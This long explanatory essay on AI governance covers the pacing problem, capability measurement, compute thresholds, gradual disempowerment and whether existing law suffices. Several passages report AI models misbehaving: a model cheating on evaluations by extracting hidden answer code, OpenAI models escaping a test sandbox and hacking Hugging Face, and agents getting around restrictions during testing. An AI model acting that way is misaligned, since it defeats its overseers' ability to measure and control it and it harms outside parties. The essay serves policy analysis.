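# Can institutions govern the influence of AI as fast as its capabilities grow?

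## What it means for governance to keep pace with AI

AI governance is the set of laws, regulations, standards and institutional practices through which societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. It currently focuses mainly on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and operating software. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. The institutions that have to deal with the results, such as election authorities, courts, financial regulators and scientific journals, are mostly far older than the technology.

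AI influence is the effect of AI systems on an institution's decisions, or on the information behind them. A voter asks a chatbot how two candidates differ on pensions and votes based on the answer. A lawyer files a brief written by a language model, and the judge has to work out whether the cases it cites exist. Competing landlords use the same software to suggest rents, and their rents rise together even though the landlords have never spoken to each other. A scientist reviewing a paper for a journal gives the manuscript to a model and submits the model's verdict. The rental software comes close to making the decision itself. The voter, the judge and the journal's editor still decide, but they use information that an AI system has shaped. This influence isn't necessarily harmful, and the voter may come away better informed.

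### Authority, technical understanding and legitimacy

Governance capacity is an institution's ability to govern the influence of AI, and it has three parts. Authority is the legal power to make rules, demand information, and stop or punish conduct. Technical understanding means having the staff, tools and access needed to judge what an AI system does. Legitimacy means that those affected accept the institution's right to decide.

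An organisation can have one of these and lack the others. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had technical understanding but no authority when it evaluated Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in the autumn of 2026. It spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff, but the terms of access let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

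The United States Congress is in roughly the opposite position. It could subpoena the unredacted report, as the commentator thezvi urges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors). But Congress would also need people who can understand the report. Even METR's specialists changed their minds several times about what might slow Anthropic down as they received more detailed data.

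Legitimacy is a separate issue. METR answers to no electorate, and if it had the power to halt a training run, many people would reasonably ask who gave it that power. Secrecy adds to the problem because the public has to take METR's conclusions on trust. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that full disclosure could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

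### The pacing problem and three clocks

Law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern. This is called the pacing problem. With AI, it takes the form of what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which systems quickly become more capable while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

Those same researchers faced the problem themselves. They published the first edition of their report in January 2025 and issued an interim update that October. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why in their title, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Over those months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5 per cent to about 25 per cent.

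It helps to time three processes separately: growth in capability, diffusion and institutional response. Capability is what AI systems can do when tested. Diffusion is the spread of a capability into use by people, firms and governments. It is very uneven, with over half the population using AI in some countries and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Institutional response time is the time from the appearance of a problem or a proposed rule until a rule is in force and applied.

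Whether an institution must keep pace with AI's capabilities or with their adoption depends on the kind of influence it governs. In experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as content that people write, but this capability doesn't change an election until campaigns or voters use such content. An election authority can therefore reasonably track how widely it is used. An institution concerned about AI research that speeds itself up doesn't have that extra time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were internal, with training runs that finished between July and October 2026. A regulator that waits for a public release learns about such capabilities late.

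### How researchers measure capability growth

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, generally 50 or 80 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks from a set of more than a hundred, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success at each task length, and finds the length at which the line crosses 50 per cent. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* the model's 50 per cent horizon, the curve has the form

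P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually spends less time on them, since agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

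Most attention goes to the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. From 2019 to 2025 it was about seven months, so the horizon grew a little more than threefold each year. Later estimates put it at about four months, or eightfold growth each year. The difference matters a great deal to anyone drafting a rule, but the estimates are uncertain. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, because the new tasks lowered its horizon estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

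Since then, the models' time horizons have become harder to measure. From May 2026 METR marked any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks were too short to measure it. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported detecting more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored such runs. On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on reporting by The Information, gives the result as a horizon of about one working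 week for recent models and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. This account is second-hand but fits the earlier readings.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so even models that have no tests in common can receive comparable scores. The best score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. This steady rise is consistent with a horizon that keeps doubling, just as decibels rise steadily when sound power multiplies. Epoch AI also checked whether progress had sped up by fitting eight growth curves to each of its data sets, using four ways of selecting the data points. Progress on the index and other measures sped up around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before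 they answer. It is less clear whether progress also sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

METR's public case about Anthropic centres on the company's own version of this index. In November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The index alone gives 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of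 training.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the "twice as fast" estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate is therefore better evidence about one company than about the industry, and outsiders cannot examine most of what METR relied on. Still, even the low estimates put the pace above its earlier level.

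### What the measures leave out

Neither measure captures influence on society. METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its human timings describe someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire, and agents do worse when METR scores their work holistically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes much further, arguing from usage data inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply, and that this gap is widening. Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's measured pace only doubled. Self-reports of this kind are weak evidence, but the difference suggests that a large gain on individual tasks can shrink considerably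 before it reaches an organisation's results.

The measures can also understate AI's influence. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which is right for its purpose. But volume is the difficulty for an office that has to read what it receives. A model with a modest time horizon can write a thousand plausible court filings, comments on a draft regulation or journal submissions without any rise in measured capability. Neither measure records who uses a model, whether they believe its output, or whether that output changes a decision.

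### Three meanings of keeping pace

In the most literal sense, governance keeps pace when what a law or policy assumes AI can do matches what AI can do now. Almost nobody, including the developers, meets this standard. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, even though no legislation was needed. On the latest estimate, the time horizon doubles in about that time.

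A less demanding definition is that governance keeps pace as long as harms stay within bounds. Existing rules can sometimes achieve this. For example, a lawyer's duty to vouch for court filings covers an invented citation whether a clerk or a language model made it up. Even a new AI statute may not contain harms if the agency in charge has no staff to enforce it.

The last meaning is correction, the ability to notice a mistake and undo it before it becomes permanent. How fast an institution must act depends on when its mistakes become irreversible, which differs from one institution to the next. A journal can retract a paper years after publication, though this sets back anyone who built on it. An election authority may have only weeks before the winners take office. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no later chance to correct the mistake. Institutions can also make mistakes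 in how they respond to AI. Bengio and colleagues give equal weight to the risk that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions and the risk that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A government that can easily repeal a bad rule can regulate on weaker evidence.

People who disagree about whether governance can keep pace with AI often mean different things by "keeping pace". One view is that lawmaking is too slow by design, because the deliberation, consultation and review that make law acceptable take longer than the growth of AI capabilities allows. Critics of this view answer that institutions need to keep up with how fast AI spreads into use, which gives them time, and that existing law covers most of what AI does. Others blame industry power and political choice. Kornbluh (2026), for example, argues in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the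 United States let the industry write its own safety rules. Reformers from all of these camps propose either speeding institutions up, for instance with default rules that take effect when an agency misses its deadline, or slowing AI development down.

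## The view that lawmaking is too slow by design

Some scholars and officials believe that governance would trail AI even if legislators understood the technology and no company lobbied them, because the steps that make law careful, predictable and acceptable take time. The argument is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge reasoned that a society can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if it knows about them and can still change the technology. These conditions rarely hold together, because a young technology is easy to change but nobody knows what it will do, and once its effects are plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and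 institutions have adjusted to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

The Centre for Future Generations argues in *The closing window for AI governance* that the European Union's AI Act may be premature and could lock institutions into the wrong path. The think tank also objects that the Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. Both complaints can be true. A faster parliament would not escape Collingridge's dilemma, because half of the dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. His remedy was corrigibility, which means preferring choices that people can later reverse.

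### Where the time goes

The pacing problem is central to the work of Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argues that technologies are developing ever faster while the legal mechanisms that oversee them are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. He blames gridlocked legislatures, "ossified" regulation and slow courts. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he observed that governance traditionally covers safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise issues such as privacy and autonomy.

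Legislatures are slow partly because of veto points, the stages at which someone can stop a bill. A federal bill in the United States normally has to get through committees and floor votes in two chambers, usually needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and then goes to the president. Opponents can stop it by winning at any one of these stages. If a bill had a 70 per cent chance of passing each of five independent stages, it would become law about 17 per cent of the time. The stages exist for a good reason, to stop a temporary majority from imposing a hasty law on everyone else.

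Statutes often leave the details to agencies. In the United States, an agency usually has to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft rule, invites public comments, responds to the significant ones and justifies its final text. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is weak, so agencies assemble long records before they act. An agency that has spent years on a rule is reluctant to reopen it when the technology changes.

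Litigation can then add more delay, because companies can challenge a new rule and ask a judge to suspend it. Where no rule exists, courts can develop one case by case, but usually only after someone has suffered harm and sued. AI makes such cases harder to bring. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that builds an application on it, the organisation that deploys it and the user, and that harms are difficult to trace to a particular design choice.

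Lawmakers also wait for evidence of harm, which tests before release may not provide. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar, so a regulator who saw only the scores would have missed the problem. Official statistics can also miss important changes. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over internal transport while the staff go on picking and packing. Employment figures still show the same jobs, even if hours, pay or the pace of work have changed.

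Finally, drafters write rules for the technology they know at the time. In his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland compares regulations to a "snapshot" of something moving quickly away.

### The training-compute threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, when this total exceeds 10^25. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26. A common approximation for the total is

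C ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10^25, well over the European line.

The measure has practical advantages for lawmakers. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on safety tests that a model might recognise and game. It also used to track capability fairly well, because earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power. Since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

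Inference-time scaling weakens the link between training compute and capability. It means giving a finished model more computing power when it runs, as reasoning models do. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10^24 operations in training, just under the European threshold. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations. If the model instead generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses a hundred times as many operations and may solve problems that it would otherwise fail, but its training compute stays the same.

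More efficient algorithms cause a second problem. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates from Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while training compute grows four- to fivefold. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, a capability that required 10^25 operations would require about 10^24 two years later. A fixed threshold would then miss some capable models. It would also catch more models each year as training runs grew, including some that were no longer exceptional.

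The threshold still has some use. Bengio and colleagues say only that recent advances "may challenge" its effectiveness, and the AI Act allows the European Commission to revise the number or designate a model that falls below it, though someone at the Commission has to notice the change and act on it.

Bengio and colleagues conclude more broadly that it is hard to write policies that will still suit the technology when they take effect, because the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. At the growth rates in the previous section, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold in three years, and one that doubles every four months about 500-fold. Bengio and colleagues don't conclude that regulation is futile, and they note that China, the European Union and the United States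 have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosures and incident reporting, which could shorten the wait for evidence.

### The view from inside government

Many policymakers accept this diagnosis. Satariano and Kang drew on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts for *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in late September 2026. They reported that AI had made the gap between policymaking and technology one of the widest ever. Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who had worked on AI policy in government, told them that governments think in "years, not weeks or months". Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said at a news conference that the legislators who adopted the AI Act in 2024 could not have imagined what AI can do now.

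Interviews can't establish how wide the gap is by historical standards, and some of the obstacles in the article are not structural. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous for the public. That day Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, approached the Republican Jay Obernolte on the floor, and the two quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later it had not reached a vote. Some members wanted to wait until after the November midterm elections, others were reluctant to restrain an industry that President Trump wanted to keep free of regulation, and companies lobbied intensely. Drafting was quick, so most of the delay came from political choices. Someone who thinks the lag is structural can reply that veto points made those choices decisive, because opponents could stall the bill by not acting on it.

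### Gradual disempowerment

So far the argument has treated institutions as slow but otherwise intact. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that AI influence can weaken the institutions meant to govern it. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as companies, officials and citizens follow their ordinary incentives.

The argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, though imperfectly. The essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions this premise, pointing out that it assumes institutions work well enough to correct themselves. If they don't, people have less to lose, but their institutions are also less able to respond to AI.

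Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on institutions' dependence on people. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and officials can refuse orders. Their evidence includes rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The record of oil producers is mixed, however. *Margin Play* (2026), a study of oil exploration off Brazil, summarises research that attributes the difference between Norway and Nigeria to the institutional capacity each country built before or alongside production. Strong institutions can apparently survive a government's reduced dependence on taxpayers if they are in place early enough.

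The argument continues that people lose this leverage as AI replaces human labour and judgement. Slow regulation contributes to this loss. An employer has to comply with wage and safety rules and pay social contributions for a human worker, while an AI system brings few equivalent costs, so each year of regulatory delay makes replacement more attractive. Evidence that replacement has begun is limited. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

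*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, raises a different objection, that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the capital and governments could tax what AI systems earned. In this view, the likelier danger is that a small group of owners and officials would hold most of the power. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the point about taxation, warning that a state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would gain leverage over them if they came to live on its payments. For most citizens, control by a small elite would not be much better than no human control at all.

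Kulveit and colleagues then argue that AI would act on existing bad incentives more effectively, and that failures would spread from one system to another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its economic power to shape law and public attitudes, and AI companies have a similar interest in resisting rules that would cost them money. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that reinforces the decline and leave out conflict, mobilisation and resistance. This is a little unfair, since they do discuss protest and argue that AI surveillance could suppress it. But resistance is already visible. In a 2026 New York Times poll, 61 per cent of likely voters in the United States opposed building AI data centres.

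The last step is that people's loss of influence becomes irreversible. Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which officials come to see human deliberation as inefficient, delegate more decisions to AI, lose the ability to judge those decisions and eventually cannot contest them. Early evidence supports part of this, since reliance on AI tools seems to weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept AI output without enough scrutiny. Permanent disempowerment is a large extrapolation from that evidence. The critical notes suggest that a gradual process would leave time to understand the problem and respond, but that depends on institutions responding faster than the process unfolds, which the pacing problem puts in doubt.

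### Is a lag behind capability a lag behind harm?

The main objection to the structural view is that lawmaking should be judged by whether it keeps harms within bounds, not by how far it lags behind capability. General standards can also outlast a technology. A duty to take reasonable care or a ban on deceptive trade practices doesn't mention any particular machine, so nobody has to rewrite it when the machines change. Marchant's work on the pacing problem allows for this approach, and *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (Marchant and Carter, 2011) discusses regulation that relies on broad principles rather than detailed rules.

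Liu answers that governance lag is "upstream" of harm. It determines whether anyone detects a harm and limits it before it becomes entrenched, so it multiplies other risks even when it causes no damage itself. Liu concedes that existing laws and standards already deal with important parts of the problem. But for robots, they don't provide regular reporting on where the machines are in use and how they affect people's work.

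Askland's introduction suggests another reply. A court cannot apply a principle well if it misunderstands the facts. To decide whether a company took reasonable care in training a frontier model, a judge needs to know what careful training involves, which changes with the technology. A general standard means legislators don't have to keep rewriting the law, but judges and regulators still have to keep learning about the technology.

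The objection also assumes that some time passes between a capability emerging and the harm it causes. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release in Europe, so it is unclear how far the Act applies to this incident. Laws against computer intrusion are general enough to cover some such cases, but they are usually enforced only after the break-in. Supporters of the Act reply that it was designed to evolve and gives regulators the power to demand information, appoint outside experts and order fixes. Those powers could prevent the next such incident only if regulators learned enough about a model while it was still in testing.

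## The view that institutions have time and existing law suffices

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think institutions have more time than capability measures suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that a capability changes society only when people put it to use, and that this takes decades. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI as they would of any tool, and that it will spread much as earlier inventions did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

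A related argument, made mostly by lawyers and policy analysts who favour light regulation, is that laws on fraud, negligence, discrimination and antitrust already cover most of the harm AI can do. This argument doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly, because good general law would still work if the technology spread quickly. If the law does have gaps, slow diffusion wouldn't make up for them.

### From invention to diffusion

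The Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, innovation is the process of turning them into products, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with software. Large language models are the new method, and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals who build simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and software could become extremely personalised as society adapts.

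Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion holds however fast invention becomes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had led people to support their view, because one product release is poor evidence about AI's trajectory.

Innovation is slower because products have to work outside the laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. This took over two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. An AI agent that completes nine payments out of ten may do well on a benchmark, but no accounts department could leave it unsupervised. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper proposing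 that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

AI adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool, made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it flagged were ones doctors had already begun to treat.

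Diffusion can also require organisations to change how they work. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from just switching power sources. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The analogy with electrification is limited because a factory owner had to alter a building, while a chatbot runs on a phone that its user already has. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people may have access to a tool without using it, and that habits and workflows still take time to change. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse. The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. The history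 of electrification is a good guide to tools that people must learn to use, but a system that could redesign workflows would remove some of the delay.

### Slow firms and fast users

The essay's adoption figures date from August 2024, when 40 per cent of adults in the United States used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI in any business function rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would be using it in early 2031. ChatGPT's audience grew faster, from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, doubling roughly every ten months.

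These numbers aren't strictly comparable, as one is a share of firms in one country and the other a worldwide count of people. The firm figure also counts a two-person bakery the same as a bank, and a manager may answer "no" while employees use chatbots on their own phones. But there are good reasons to expect a gap, since a person needs only a phone, while a firm has to choose a product, check what happens to its data, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe occur in organisations.

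Whether firm adoption or personal use is the better measure depends on how AI reaches an institution. Software that suggests rents affects a housing market only if landlords adopt it, so firm adoption is the better measure there. A voter, a lawyer working alone or a scientist reviewing a paper can use a chatbot without waiting for an organisation to change how it works, so personal use is the better measure for elections, courts and science. It is still crude, because it counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as a juror who asks about the case.

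Personal use also bypasses some of the safety limits in the essay, which rely on a hospital or medical regulator standing between the software and the patient. When patients ask a chatbot directly, there is no such check. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but also noted that people often turn to chatbots for help with tax and welfare rules, a service that governments were slow to offer. A wrong answer could cause someone to lose a benefit. An agency can put off buying AI for years, but in the meantime it has to deal with what the public sends it or believes because of AI.

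### Resilience instead of early restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm instead of trying to foresee and prevent all of it, since nobody can predict AI's risks well. They draw on Marchant, the pacing-problem scholar, and his co-author Stevens, who set out four approaches to a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before harm occurs, and liability applies afterward. The fourth, resilience, means preparing beforehand to limit the damage, so that a system keeps its essential functions after a shock. In practice this includes early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and better AI tools for defenders.

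Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most "nonproliferation" policies, such as requiring licences to build powerful models or banning open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that falling costs make such limits harder to enforce. If a few companies supplied every application, a flaw in one model would also affect all the applications that used it. A model can't always distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be planning a sales campaign or a fraud, so email filters and browser protections are better places to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also question the policies' legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

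In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the argument in a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they wrote that slow diffusion explains gradual change in the labour market but offers no protection from attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before they do damage. They argue that safety depends on whether a capability helps defenders more than attackers. Their example is automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders put them to good use. They accept that earlier transitions in cybersecurity were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

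They also argue that restricting models gains little time, because publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. But then hospitals and power companies have only those few months to strengthen their defences. Resilience also needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they concede that the United States handles these badly after "decades of accumulating veto points". The federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing rules, which their opponents also support. Their alternative to emergency powers therefore depends on the same lawmaking process whose speed is in dispute.

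### Harm before release

OpenAI was still testing its models, with some of their usual refusals reduced, when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role a few days later (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes several more episodes in which OpenAI agents got around restrictions during evaluations.

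These incidents count against one part of the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI's risks lie mainly in deployment rather than development, and that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. In these incidents, the harm began in a less critical setting. It did not require a company to launch a product or a customer to adopt one, so a regulator watching adoption figures would have had no warning.

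The evidence on resilience is mixed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role, which somewhat supports relying on defences outside the developer. But outsiders then waited days to learn whose models were involved. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend compulsory incident reporting, which is meant to shorten such waits. In September they described their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community. The latter has largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, but a handful of test failures can't settle the dispute.

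### How far existing law reaches

According to Hendrix, many observers thought OpenAI was shifting blame to its AI by calling the incident "unprecedented", when its executives and engineers had created the conditions for it. If they are right, the long-established law of negligence may apply. It makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they didn't intend it.

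Dickinson (2026) builds a general theory on this kind of example in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that societies have repeatedly met new technologies, from the printing press to the elevator, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. In his view, governments already have what they need in tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence), contract law, due process and criminal law. These rules apply to everyone, and judges adapt them case by case, so the law changes only as far as real disputes require.

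Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute think tank, told a House subcommittee that every state already has general laws to deal with real harms from AI (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would in any other context. The US Justice Department takes a similar view of the rules of evidence. Thierer wants states to police harmful uses of AI but not its development.

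General law works best when victims know that someone has harmed them and can trace the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. A faulty car is fairly easy to identify after a crash, but researchers still dispute what recommendation feeds do to their users, and regulators have been slow to act. Much of AI's influence on information resembles the social media case. A voter who relies on a chatbot's false account of a candidate's policy will rarely know it, and has no obvious loss for a court to compensate.

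Some defenders of existing law would accept new statutes. Thierer wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models and make federal bodies responsible for the models' safety, possibly with some transparency requirements. Narayanan and Kapoor support regulation of new high-stakes uses. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

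### The cost of acting early

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, warns in its regulatory comments of "targeting errors", meaning rules that ban useful applications while missing the harmful ones. It also argues that the fixed costs of legal review and paperwork burden small firms most. Dickinson adds that large technology companies have the strongest incentive to shape complicated rules, so a law meant to restrain them may protect them from competitors.

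According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, premature rules do more damage than continued study because legal mistakes are hard to correct. A simple comparison shows what this depends on. Suppose that a rule written today has probability *p* of being badly wrong, that a wrong rule costs *K* a year, and that it stays in force for *L* years. Suppose too that any rule would prevent harm of *H* a year, and that learning enough to write a good one takes *W* years. Waiting is then cheaper if

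*pKL* > *HW*

If *K* and *H* are equal and the early rule has an even chance of being wrong, waiting three years is better only if a bad rule would last more than six years. Veto points make bad rules last longer, which strengthens the case for waiting, but they also delay the good rule. If the harm is irreversible, *H* continues after the rule takes effect, and acting early is better.

Proponents of this view often cite Colorado as an example of the mistakes that come from legislating early. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and its legislators later voted to delay it because of its costs and confusing provisions. Thierer, writing for Reason, called the law a cautionary tale. Yet the legislators acted before the law took effect, which suggests that some mistakes are fairly easy to correct.

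Thierer had already proposed a pause on AI regulation in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025). The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* cites commercial spaceflight as a precedent. In 2004 Congress restricted new safety regulation of the industry for a "learning period", and the industry grew. But that restriction concerned the safety of people on board, who had agreed to the risk, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

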